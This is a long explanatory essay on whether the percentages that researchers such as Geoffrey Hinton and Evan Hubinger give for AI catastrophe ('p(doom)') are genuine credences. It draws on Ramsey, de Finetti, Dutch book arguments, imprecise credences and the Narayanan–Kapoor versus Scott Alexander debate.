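# Are casually stated percentages for AI catastrophe real probabilities?

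## The figures and the ways they can be read

People who build or study artificial intelligence often give a percentage for how likely they think AI is to cause a catastrophe. They do so on podcasts, at conferences and on social media, and informally call the number p(doom), short for "probability of doom". "Doom" has no agreed meaning. Some speakers mean literal human extinction (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*), while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

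Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, has put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10 to 20%. When an anchor read him that figure on CNN's *The Lead with Jake Tapper* in August 2026, Hinton replied that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

A listener who hears both remarks cannot easily tell how to interpret Hinton's 10 to 20%. He may believe it, roughly or exactly. He may have needed an answer for an interviewer, or he may have wanted people to worry. The same doubt applies to any percentage or range that someone gives in public for an AI catastrophe (a "stated figure").

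### Where p(doom) came from

The term seems to go back to a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning, probability and the dangers of advanced AI. For more than a decade, the forum's members and some AI researchers used it as shorthand. It reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn publicly about AI.

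The term P(doom) reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (roughly, how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), publicly backed Coxon and added his own figure for the risk. According to PBS News' *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (2026), the warnings revived a long-running debate about human survival. By October, Harford (2026) was calling the term "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*.

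The figures people quote differ in size and in what they refer to. Hinton, for example, gave a figure with a time limit in a July 2025 stage interview, which dig.watch summarises in *Are we creating alien beings?*

| Speaker | Stated figure | Event, as reported | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | AI kills all humans within the next decade | September 2026 | Axios |
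| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | September 2025 | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 20% | catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years | July 2025 | dig.watch |
| Elon Musk | around 20% | "p(doom)", not specified further | reported September 2026 | Scribner |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "p(doom)", not specified further | reported September 2026 | Scribner |
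| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | no number | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | reported September 2026 | Scribner |

LeCun declines to give a figure because he thinks any guess would be a wild one, and he offers a comparison instead. Reports of the figures also become less accurate as people repeat them. Scribner reports that Hinton put the number at 10 to 20% on CNN, but in the transcript of that interview only the anchor states the number, and Hinton replies with the remark about guessing.

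### What a probability claim contains

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a definite claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If a householder has a credence of 0.2, or 20%, that her old boiler will break down before the end of winter, she is about as confident of a breakdown as she would be of drawing a red ball from a bag of two red balls and eight white ones.

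The end of winter is the horizon, the date by which the event must happen for the claim to be true. If a friend asks her about the next five winters instead, her figure should go up, even though her opinion of the boiler has not changed.

She may also think that a hard frost would make a breakdown much more likely. Suppose she gives a hard frost a 20% chance, and a breakdown a 60% chance if the frost comes and a 10% chance if it does not. The last two figures are conditional probabilities, because each assumes that something else does or does not happen. Her overall probability of a breakdown is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2. She can tell one neighbour "60%, if we get a hard frost" and another "20%" while holding the same view.

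Finally, she may feel that no single number fits and give a range, such as 10 to 30%. Her estimate may waver within that range, or her evidence may be too thin to favour any one value in it. Philosophers call the second state of belief an imprecise credence.

Estimates of AI risk are also hard to compare when their conditions or time limits differ. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, gave 50% in October 2026, on the condition that someone creates artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His figure looks five times as high as Hubinger's "over 10%", but Hubinger's has a ten-year limit and no such condition, so the two men might not disagree. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly but a few lines later describes the same claim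 as a chance of destruction "by 2030". If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be only about 4% over the four years to 2030.

### Five readings of a stated figure

On the most demanding reading, a stated figure is a considered probability, meaning a credence that the speaker reached by thinking about a defined event, its time limit and the evidence. Such a speaker should be able to name the event and the deadline. The figure should be lower for five years than for fifty, stay roughly the same when the question is reworded, and change only for reasons that the speaker can give. Often the speaker will also show some of the reasoning. When Bengio explained a figure of around 20% in July 2023, he started from a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade and a better-than-even chance that AI or people would turn the technology against humanity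 at scale. Those two multiply to more than 25%, so Bengio either took something else into account or did not simply multiply, but a critic can still see which step to dispute.

Many people have real but imprecise beliefs, which they report as a round number or a loose range. Someone with such a belief would probably hedge and be indifferent between nearby values, but firmly reject distant ones. Hinton often talks this way. Fortune reported that in April 2025 he said the chance of AI taking control was very likely more than 1% and less than 99%, then offered "sort of 10% to 20%". According to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he said on the BBC programme Newsnight in September 2026 that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate but 1% was a silly one, and added that nobody knows how to work the number out. Someone who rejects 1% but accepts 10% as reasonable seems to have some belief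 about the matter, even if it is imprecise.

A speaker who has never settled on a number may construct a plausible one when an interviewer asks, with no stable belief behind it. Harford suggests that a person tired of keeping track of so many considerations might "just make up a number". If that is what happens, the figure should depend on things that have no bearing on AI, such as the wording of the question, the scale on offer, or a number the interviewer has just mentioned. Related answers should also be inconsistent, so that the same person might give a higher figure for extinction than for catastrophe of any kind. A wide range is weaker evidence of a made-up number than it looks. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, recounts that Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, said that year that he moved back and forth between values. His view is usually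 summarized as 5 to 50%. Shear may have been making up a new number each time, or he may have been describing an imprecise credence fairly accurately. People can also decline to make up a number. When pressed for one in 2023, Hinton laughed and said "somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent", according to the transcript in the post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*.

A speaker may also hold a real belief and then adjust it before speaking, either out of respect for other people's judgement or to suit the audience. Forecasters distinguish an independent impression, which is what a person would believe before giving weight to the opinions of others, from an all-things-considered view, which is what the person believes afterwards. In 2024 Hinton gave more than 50% for the first and 10 to 20% for the second. The lower number is still a credence, and arguably the better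 one. As for adjusting to the audience, Coxon alleged in September 2026 that many executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press and express fear in private. That is one departing employee's account, but it can be tested. If it is right, the same person should give different figures to different listeners, with no new evidence in between and no mention of anyone else's opinion.

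The figure may also be a signal whose exact value hardly matters, a way of saying "I am worried" or "take this seriously" in the vocabulary of people who like probabilities. Axios offers a variant in which a 10% p(doom) inside a laboratory can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty" about a technology without precedent. Under this reading, a speaker challenged on the number should readily give it up but keep the warning, and should not much care whether a journalist prints 10% or 15%. Something close to this happened in October 2026, after Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had dismissed Hinton's 10 to 20% as "not grounded on science". *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hinton's answer that he was not predicting anything specific but was pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

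Hinton's bus comparison shows how easily these readings mix. It works only if the chance is somewhere near 10%, since people board buses every day at a risk of one in a million or so. Hinton was using the figure as a warning, but the warning depended on a rough credence. A single speaker can hold a vague belief, lower it out of respect for colleagues, round it off, and choose to say it aloud because it will alarm people. Different readings may also fit different speakers. Roundness alone can't distinguish a rough credence from an answer made up on the spot or a signal, because we would expect round numbers from all three.

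### Credence, sincerity and grounds

People arguing about p(doom) often conflate three questions: whether the figure is a credence, whether the speaker is sincere, and whether the figure is well founded.

Most of the criticism in September and October 2026 concerned the grounds for the figures. Gold (2026) writes in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a track record of predicting one. Gold worries that journalists will hear "10%" from Anthropic's alignment lead as an expert estimate. Shendruk similarly complains that the number sounds scientific and lends authority to a wild claim. Huang's remark is also a criticism of the grounds. These critics may well be right about the grounds, and Scribner, who is not arguing a case, also says that no scientific way of determining the odds exists.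 But people often believe things, with varying degrees of confidence, on thin evidence. Hubinger might still believe "over 10%" even if he could not defend it to a statistician.

A figure is sincere if it matches what the speaker thinks. Some people also questioned sincerity in September 2026, when, as Axios reported, they cast Hubinger's post as fear marketing for a company weeks away from a stock market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion. Coxon's allegation is instead that the figures people give in public are lower than what they believe. A motive for shading the truth doesn't reveal what any particular speaker thinks, so neither suspicion settles whether a given figure is sincere.

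Having a credence, being sincere and giving a well-founded figure are separate things, and most combinations of them are possible. A researcher who privately believes 50% but tells a reporter 10% has a credence but is not sincere about it. A guest who makes up "15%" during an interview and mistakes it for a long-held opinion is sincere but may have no credence to report. A spokesman who reads out the result of a careful forecasting study without believing it gives a well-founded figure that is not his own.

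Hinton's answer to CNN fits this scheme only in part. He said there is "no real, good evidence" on which to base such numbers, so he does not claim to have solid grounds. It is less clear whether he has a credence, because "guess" can mean either a weakly supported belief or a number given only to have something to say. He also used the phrase "gut feeling", which suggests belief, but whether a gut feeling is definite enough to count as a credence depends on tests that philosophers have proposed for having one.

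## What would make a spoken percentage a credence

In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by how far a person would act on it. He rejected the idea that a degree of belief is the strength of a feeling, because people often feel nothing about the things they are surest of. Hardly anyone, for example, has a feeling about whether the floor will hold.

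His example is a walker at a crossroads who thinks one of the two roads leads where he wants to go but isn't sure. He sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. Suppose the wrong road would add an hour to his trip, and he would accept a detour of at most six minutes to ask. Then he puts the chance that he is wrong at 6/60, or 10%, because at that value a six-minute detour takes as much time as it saves on average. His credence in his road is therefore 90%, although he has never thought of a number.

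A credence in Ramsey's sense can exist before anyone expresses it as a number. When Hinton calls such estimates guesses, he may be guessing at the number that fits a belief he already has.

### Belief as a betting price

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti went further and identified a person's degree of belief with the price at which she would bet. Suppose the householder with the old boiler would pay up to $20 for a ticket that pays $100 if the boiler breaks down this winter, and would sell the same ticket for $20. Her betting quotient, the price divided by the stake, is 0.2, so on de Finetti's view her credence is also 0.2.

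De Finetti wrote in *Probabilism* (1989, first published in Italian in 1931) that experience can never prove a person's probability right or wrong. He let a person set any price, as long as their probabilities fit together. A numerologist may give 9/10 to the number 7 coming up in a lottery draw and 8/10 to 39. He must then give at least 7/10 to both coming up, because the chance that at least one doesn't is at most 1/10 + 2/10, or 3/10. De Finetti agreed that the numerologist was crazy, but could find no error in his logic.

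The argument for this requirement is that people whose prices do not fit together can be sold bets that lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a simple example. Someone has a credence of 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its negation, and pays 51 cents for a $1 ticket on each. She spends $1.02 and collects exactly $1, whether or not the claim is true. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

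Percentages for AI catastrophe can produce the same result. Suppose a podcast guest gives 15% for human extinction and later, in answer to another question, 10% for a catastrophe of any kind, extinction included. If she treats both figures as prices for $100 tickets, a bookmaker can sell her the extinction ticket for $15 and buy the catastrophe ticket from her for $10, and she loses at least $5 whatever happens.

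| Outcome | Extinction ticket, which she bought | Catastrophe ticket, which she sold | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | +$85 | −$90 | −$5 |
| Catastrophe short of extinction | −$15 | −$90 | −$105 |
| Neither | −$15 | +$10 | −$5 |

She loses at least $5 whatever happens, assuming someone would be there to settle the bets in the first row. By the Dutch book theorem, whenever a person's prices break the rules of probability, some combination of bets guarantees a loss. The rules are that no probability is negative, that a logical truth has probability 1, and that the probability that one or the other of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of their probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955: if the prices obey the rules, no combination of bets guarantees a loss. De Finetti called prices that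 allow no guaranteed loss coherent.

The guest gave a higher percentage to one outcome than to a broader outcome that includes it, which is a mistake even if she never bets. The threat of losing money cannot explain why, because she could refuse to bet. A bookmaker who took the other side of both bets would also guarantee her a profit, which the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a Czech book. Ramsey and de Finetti both understood incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, and that reading answers the objection better.

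Lina Eriksson and Hájek argued in "What are degrees of belief?" (2007) that credences are not betting prices. They imagine a Zen monk who is more confident of some things than of others but has no preferences at all. He has credences, but no bet appeals to him more than any other. Price and belief can also differ in someone who is willing to bet. Suppose a student has to quote a betting price on a long formula that she knows to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood. Any price between 0 and 1 exposes her to a sure loss, so she might do best to quote 1, although her confidence is somewhere in the middle. Eriksson and Hájek concluded that degree of belief is a basic concept, which philosophers should stop trying to define through bets or preferences.

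Ramsey himself wrote in 1926 that betting was a sound but inexact way to measure belief, since some people like to gamble and others don't, and the offer of a bet may itself change a person's opinion. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he treated subjective probability as a condition of consistency within the theory that people act to get the best expected result, and no longer as a psychological quantity.

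David Lewis and other philosophers have held that we attribute credences to people to make sense of them as a whole. An interpreter looks for the combination of beliefs and desires that best explains what a person does and says, given what she has had the chance to learn. No single bet or remark settles what she believes, so a "10%" in an interview has to be read together with the speaker's other answers, the comparisons he accepts and the reasons he gives. Actions are ambiguous because different beliefs and desires can lead to the same act. For example, someone who buys three smoke alarms may think a fire is likely, or may think it unlikely but be terrified of one.

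### The urn comparison

Decision analysts often replace the bet with a comparison. They ask the householder whether she would rather win $1,000 if her boiler breaks down this winter or $1,000 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 10 of them red. If she chooses the boiler, her credence in a breakdown is above 10%. The analyst then increases the share of red balls until she has no preference between the two options, and that share is her credence. Because the prize is the same either way, her choice depends little on how much she values $1,000 or whether she enjoys gambling.

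The comparison doesn't work for extinction. Let *p* be a person's credence that humanity will die out before the prize is due, and *v* the value of the prize to her if she is alive. A prize paid only if humanity dies out is worth nothing to her, however high *p* is. A draw from an urn with one red ball in 100 is worth 0.01 × (1 − *p*) × *v*, which is positive unless she is certain of extinction. So even someone who is 99% sure of extinction should choose the urn.

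Offering her a bet on survival instead doesn't help. If she can choose between winning the prize if humanity survives and winning it if she draws a white ball, she should choose survival even when the urn has 99 white balls, because that bet pays in every future where she can spend the money. Both versions of the question will make her look almost certain that humanity will survive, whatever she believes.

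A loan avoids part of the problem. A worried person takes $100 today and promises to repay $200 in ten years if humanity is still here. If she values money now and money later equally, the deal is fair at a 50% chance of extinction. If she could borrow elsewhere at 3% a year, it is fair at about 33%, and at 7% a year, less than 2%. So an observer can't infer her credence from the deal without also knowing her borrowing rate.

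Bets on catastrophes that leave survivors have a milder version of this problem, since $1,000 might buy very little after a collapse. Ramsey knew that bets measure belief poorly when people care about the event itself, so he built his scale of value on "ethically neutral" propositions, whose truth doesn't matter to the person in its own right. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, later proved a version of Ramsey's result that needs no such propositions. That improves the scale, but there would still be no one to collect a prize after extinction.

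Even without a prize, an interviewer can use the urn by asking whether a guest is more confident that AI will kill everyone by 2050 or that a blind draw will produce a red ball. De Finetti himself explained the ordinary meaning of "more probable" in terms of how confident people are that something will happen and how surprised they would be if it did not. The guest's answer depends on honesty and self-knowledge, a dependence the bet was supposed to avoid. But if Eriksson and Hájek are right that credence is more basic than preference, the answer is at least about credence itself.

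### When the belief is a range

Isaac Levi and James Joyce, among other philosophers, think that one number is often a poor model of a belief. They represent a person's opinion by a set of probability functions, each of which gives every claim a precise probability. If the probability of an AI catastrophe ranges from 0.1 to 0.3 across the set, the person believes whatever is true on every function, for instance that a catastrophe is less likely than heads on a fair coin. She has no settled view on anything that is true on only some of them.

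Joyce's reason is that evenly balanced evidence can be plentiful or scarce. A gambler who has seen ten thousand tosses of a coin, half of them heads, has good reason for a credence of exactly 50% in heads. A gambler who knows only that a coin may be biased, in an unknown direction and by an unknown amount, has no more reason for 50% than for 40%. Joyce thinks a range fits the second gambler's evidence better.

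Someone with a credence of 10 to 30% will say she is more confident of a catastrophe than of drawing a red ball from the urn when 5 of the balls are red, and less confident of a catastrophe when 40 are. When 20 are red, she cannot say which she is more confident of, and adding a twenty-first red ball does not help her decide. If she thought the two were exactly equally likely, she would be more confident of drawing red as soon as the analyst added that ball.

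Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people never have such ranges. He imagines someone being offered two bets on the same claim, one immediately after the other. The first wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false, and the second reverses those payoffs. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5.

The first bet is worth taking at any credence above 40%, and the second at any credence below 60%, so a person with a single number will always want at least one of them. Suppose someone's credence instead ranges from 10% to 80%. At 10% the first bet loses $7.50 on average, and at 80% the second loses $5. A permissive rule therefore lets her turn down each bet when it is offered, and if she turns down both, she misses the $5 that taking both would have guaranteed. Elga considers several rules that would forbid this, and argues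 that no plausible rule does so while still letting the range make a difference to her choices.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, replied that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that a person with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. For instance, if she knows both offers are coming, she can compare whole plans and rule out refusing both. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, another reply to Elga, points to the difficulty of representing agnosticism with a single number. Elga still has supporters among people who use such numbers, one of whom endorsed the argument in a July 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post also called *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*.

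The dispute matters less for public figures, because Elga's conclusion is about perfectly rational people, and a podcast guest can have an imprecise belief whether or not an ideal reasoner would. The harder problem is that when such a guest says "10%", listeners cannot tell whether she is giving the bottom of her range, the middle, or a familiar number that falls inside it.

She may also be averaging. Suppose she gives 60% to a picture of AI on which the chance of catastrophe is 1%, 25% to one on which it is 10%, and 15% to one on which it is 50%. The average is 10.6%, so she says "about 10%", although she thinks 1% is probably the right figure. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) note in a footnote to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster's true belief tends to be a wide range, and that the usual scoring methods reward her for reporting its mean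 even if the median is closer to what people ordinarily understand by a belief. Averaging also requires weights, so someone who cannot say how much weight each picture deserves cannot calculate 10% rather than 1% or 50%.

A very wide range, such as 10 to 90%, expresses a belief if the speaker means the ends, and otherwise is a way of declining to answer. Someone who means them rejects 2% and 98%, and is at least as confident of a catastrophe as of drawing a red ball from 100 balls of which 10 are red. She will also change her range in response to evidence. If she learns something that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, the rules of probability move her range to roughly 25 to 96%. A range of 0 to 100% would not change, because evidence can't move a probability of 0 or 100%. Hinton ruled out nothing when he said "naught percent and 100 percent", and only a little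 when he later said "more than 1% and less than 99%".

### Expressing a credence without describing it

The philosophers Seth Yalcin and Sarah Moss deny that someone who says "there's a 10% chance" is reporting on his own mind. If Hubinger's "over 10%" meant only "my credence is over 10%", a colleague who answered "No, it's under 1%" would not be contradicting him, because both could be right about their own minds. But they plainly disagree. Yalcin compares probability talk to other speech that expresses a state of mind without describing it, as "ouch" expresses pain. Moss adds that a probabilistic opinion can be the content of an assertion, or even of knowledge, without being a claim about anyone's psychology.

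On this view, a speaker need not have had a credence before stating it. A report is accurate only if the thing it describes already exists, but a speaker can form an opinion while expressing it. An interview guest who has never considered the question may think for ten seconds, say "10%", and hold that opinion from then on. Her figure then expresses a credence, even though she has only just formed it. If the opinion is gone by the next interview, it is hard to say that she had one. A theory of what probability talk normally expresses also does not show that a particular speaker has the credence, since people can say "ouch" without being in pain.

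### Whether a credence needs a foundation

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, ask whether anyone should rely on these figures. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would want to see the evidence, because a probability isn't authoritative by itself. They look at three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic.

A forecaster can estimate a probability from past cases, as an insurer sets a driver's premium from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing the comparison group always takes judgement, but for car insurance the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For extinction by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or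 lose control of it.

A forecaster can also reason from a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate how often a huge one will hit. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, but Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions far shakier than those about asteroids. The estimates also do not address loss of control.

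That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster can earn trust through a track record, but a good record on elections would not lead anyone to believe the same person about aliens. Track records are also a poor way to detect exaggerated estimates of small risks. In one of their calculations, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show that a forecaster who never goes below 1% is worse than one who does. They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such figures, because a state that limits people's freedom owes them reasons. A reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their own claim that restrictions would increase it.

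Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had already defended such figures in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). A frequentist takes a probability to be the rate at which something happens over many repetitions, so it is hard to assign one to an event that can happen only once. Alexander first argues that percentages are useful. Reaching Pluto by 2050 and reaching the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 are both "very unlikely", but not equally so, and a percentage lets a speaker say how unlikely each is.

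Alexander also denies that a probability should convey how much the speaker knows. He gives heads a 50% chance both on a fair coin and on a coin that may be biased toward an unknown side, because he takes the number to describe the balance between outcomes. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports it can ask. For the second coin, Alexander would say 50% and explain that he would readily revise it, whereas Joyce would not settle on a single number.

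Alexander's third argument relies on Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. Their 17% for a president's impeachment works as a probability should, because it rises when impeachment becomes more likely and events they put at 17% happen about 17% of the time. If critics object to calling it a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way. His own shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 is 20%. This extension to AI is the step Narayanan and Kapoor dispute most directly, since Samotsvety's success at predicting politics may not carry over to an entirely different kind of question. Alexander himself accepts that probabilities about AI are held less firmly than probabilities about impeachment.

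One of Alexander's claims is weak. He writes that someone who knows nothing about whether AI can destroy the world should say 50%. But that person would know just as little about whether AI will make everyone rich, or whether it will leave the world much as it is. Giving each of these three incompatible outcomes 50% adds up to 150%, and a bookmaker could profit from that. Chugg and Masrani also criticize his use of 50% in the podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, where they answer each of his arguments without defending frequentism. Alexander's case depends little on the claim, though, because he goes on to say that people do know relevant things. For example, most technologies have not destroyed the world, and AI seems more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts.

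The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they largely agree with Alexander that people may in principle give probabilities to unique events, but they argue that the figures for extinction from AI lack justification and that governments should not act on them. They could accept that Bengio really has a credence of about 20% and still oppose basing legislation on it.

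Narayanan and Kapoor question in two places whether the percentages express beliefs. They suggest that the estimates mostly reflect how much different groups of people worry about AI, and they say it is unclear what forecasters report when they are very uncertain. Those are claims about how people produce the numbers, and the lack of a reference class cannot establish them. Alexander defends figures that people produce on demand. He says someone who has never considered a question may answer "I don't know, seems unlikely, maybe 1%", and that giving the number requires no more evidence than saying "unlikely". That is a fair point about evidence. But "unlikely" covers 15% as well as 1%, and if the speaker would have said 15% just as readily, the listener learned nothing from "1%" beyond "unlikely".

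### Five tests

A listener cannot offer Hinton a bet on extinction, but the accounts of credence suggest five things to look for in what a speaker says.

The first is a definite event. *What Is Probability?*, a summary of the opening chapters of de Finetti's 1974 treatise, begins with his requirement that events be well defined, since nobody can price a ticket without knowing when it pays. A speaker with a credence should be able to say what would count as the catastrophe and by when. It is enough to recognise clear cases, because a stricter test would disqualify most ordinary beliefs. The householder believes something about her boiler without having decided whether an hour without hot water is a breakdown. But the speaker should have decided whether "doom" includes a world in which everyone is alive and AI is in charge, which is too large a question to leave open.

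A credence should be fairly stable, because a disposition of the kind Ramsey described lasts longer than one conversation. If the event and the evidence stay the same, the speaker should give roughly the same figure next month, or when the question is worded differently. The figures need not match exactly, since someone with an imprecise belief may say 10% one day and 15% the next. But if a change of wording alone moved the answer from 5% to 50%, that would be hard to reconcile with any belief about the event, except one so vague that it covers both values.

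The Dutch book argument gives us a test of whether a stated percentage is coherent with the speaker's other probabilities. Nobody passes it completely, because that would require certainty about every logical truth, including those mathematicians haven't proved yet. But people can pass it in simple cases, such as not giving extinction a higher probability than catastrophe of any kind, or catastrophe within five years a higher probability than catastrophe within ten. People make mistakes even in these cases, and a speaker who corrects the mistake when someone points it out gives better evidence of a belief than one who sees nothing to correct.

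A credence should also respond to evidence, as Samotsvety's figure for impeachment does. The speaker should be able to say what would raise or lower the number, and should adjust it accordingly when that happens. This test is difficult to apply to AI. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that little evidence could change anyone's mind about extinction, a figure that stays the same for years may be a stubborn belief or a reasonable one. The speaker fails the test only if he agrees that something important has happened but keeps the same number, or changes the number and can't give a reason.

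Finally, the speaker should be able to tell the stated value from nearby ones, though the strict version of this requirement is too demanding. Alexander cites research in which the best forecasters lose accuracy when their 23% is rounded to 20%, but hardly anyone can tell 10% from 11% when thinking about a boiler. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, declines to give a p(doom) because a number would imply precision that nobody has. Someone who says "10%" can meet that objection by claiming less precision, as long as he would reject 1% and 50%.

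A speaker can pass one of these tests without having a credence. Someone who has learned "10%" as a slogan will repeat it in every interview, so consistency is weak evidence of a credence unless the speaker also gives a lower figure for a shorter period and can say what would change their mind.

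## How the figures were asked for and given

Lists of p(doom) figures rarely include the questions the speakers were answering, but transcripts usually do. Differences between the questions affect what the figures mean. A guest who volunteers "10%" has come up with the number himself, while one who replies "more or less, yes" to a number the host has read out has only gone along with it. It also helps to know whether the guest had heard the question before, what reasons he gave and how he qualified his answer.

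Hinton is the most useful speaker to follow because interviewers have been asking him about the risk since 2023 and have worded the question in many ways.

### Hinton from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 Brook Silva-Braga of CBS asked Hinton what the chances were of AI "just wiping out humanity" and whether they could put a number on it. Silva-Braga had first told him that he could laugh the question off or not answer, and Hinton did a bit of both. After his "naught percent and 100 percent", he called extinction "not inconceivable" and, according to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, added "That's all I'll say."

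Less than two minutes earlier, he had readily said that he used to think general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away but now thought it might be 20 years or less, and that he wouldn't completely rule out five. So he was willing to estimate when such AI would arrive, but not how likely it was to kill everyone. He may have had no figure for that, or he may have kept it to himself, which the post treats as plausible. Hinton still worked for Google at the time. When he left later that year, he said he wanted to be free to talk about the risks, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026).

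According to 凤凰网, he first gave a figure in 2023, a roughly 10% chance of catastrophic consequences, and raised it a year later.

In June 2024 he took questions at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. He told the audience that he put the existential threat at more than 50%, but didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. Taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he considered 10 to 20% plausible.

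By his own account, the public hears his all-things-considered view, not his independent impression. The two can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose five researchers study the question separately, and one arrives at 55% while the other four arrive at 5% each. They then compare notes, give every opinion equal weight and all adopt the average, (55 + 4 × 5) / 5 = 15%. A journalist who interviews them afterwards hears "15%" five times and may well report a consensus, even though none of them had arrived at a figure close to 15% alone and one had thought a catastrophe more likely than not.

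If Hinton reasoned in this way, his 10 to 20% mostly reflects his colleagues' opinions. To get from 55% to 15% when everyone else averages 5%, he would have to give his own opinion only a fifth of the weight. That may be wise, since he has no special reason to think he is right and they are wrong. But anyone who wants to count expert opinions should ask for independent impressions, because the same few opinions may go into many people's all-things-considered views.

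People often quote only half of what Hinton said at METR. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents "more than 50 percent" as his personal estimate and leaves out what he said about other people's opinions. News reports mostly give only the 10 to 20% figure.

In December 2024 a presenter on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme asked Hinton whether he had changed his mind about the one-in-ten chance he had given before. "Not really, 10% to 20%," he replied, and the press reported that he had shortened the odds. Although the top of this range was twice his earlier figure, Hinton seems to have thought he was giving the same answer, so he can't have meant the 10% very exactly.

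Hinton volunteered the range of 10 to 20% again in April 2025, when he told CBS that he was in the "unfortunate position" of agreeing with Elon Musk about it. Fortune reported that he also called it a "wild guess". CBS News' *“Godfather of AI” Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* gives the range as his estimate without that remark.

Two months later, on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, Hinton contrasted LeCun, who expects people to stay in control of AI, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who is sure that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. The host, Steven Bartlett, asked which of them he would bet on. In the transcript published by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton answers that the probability is somewhere in between and that he doesn't know where. He gives a figure only after that: "I often say 10 to 20% chance they'll wipe us out."

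Taken literally, that sentence describes what Hinton says in interviews. He had just stated his belief without giving a number for it. He did justify the 10 to 20%, saying that people are still making AI, that they are ingenious, and that with enough research they may find a way to build systems that never want to harm them. Those are reasons to think catastrophe is not certain, but they would support 5% or 40% about as well.

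Hinton also called the figure "just gut", which is puzzling after his remarks at METR. A gut feeling is normally a person's own view, and a year earlier his own view had been above 50%. His own estimate may have fallen by then. Or he may use "gut" for an overall judgement that already includes his colleagues' views, or he may have said "10 to 20%" so often that it felt like his own opinion.

At the AI for Good summit in July 2025, the interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, supplied the number. He said he understood from Hinton's public comments that Hinton saw a risk of about 20% of "something catastrophic" within 20 years, and asked if that was correct. "More or less, yes," Hinton replied, according to the dig.watch transcript, adding that all such numbers are gut feelings. Thompson then asked about Hinton's favourite comparison, in which AI is a cute tiger cub that may become dangerous when it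 grows up. Hinton thought 20% was a good bet for the tiger eating its owner, too. After a joke about whether this meant the tiger would eat 20% of the audience, the two men settled on a 20% chance that it would eat everyone.

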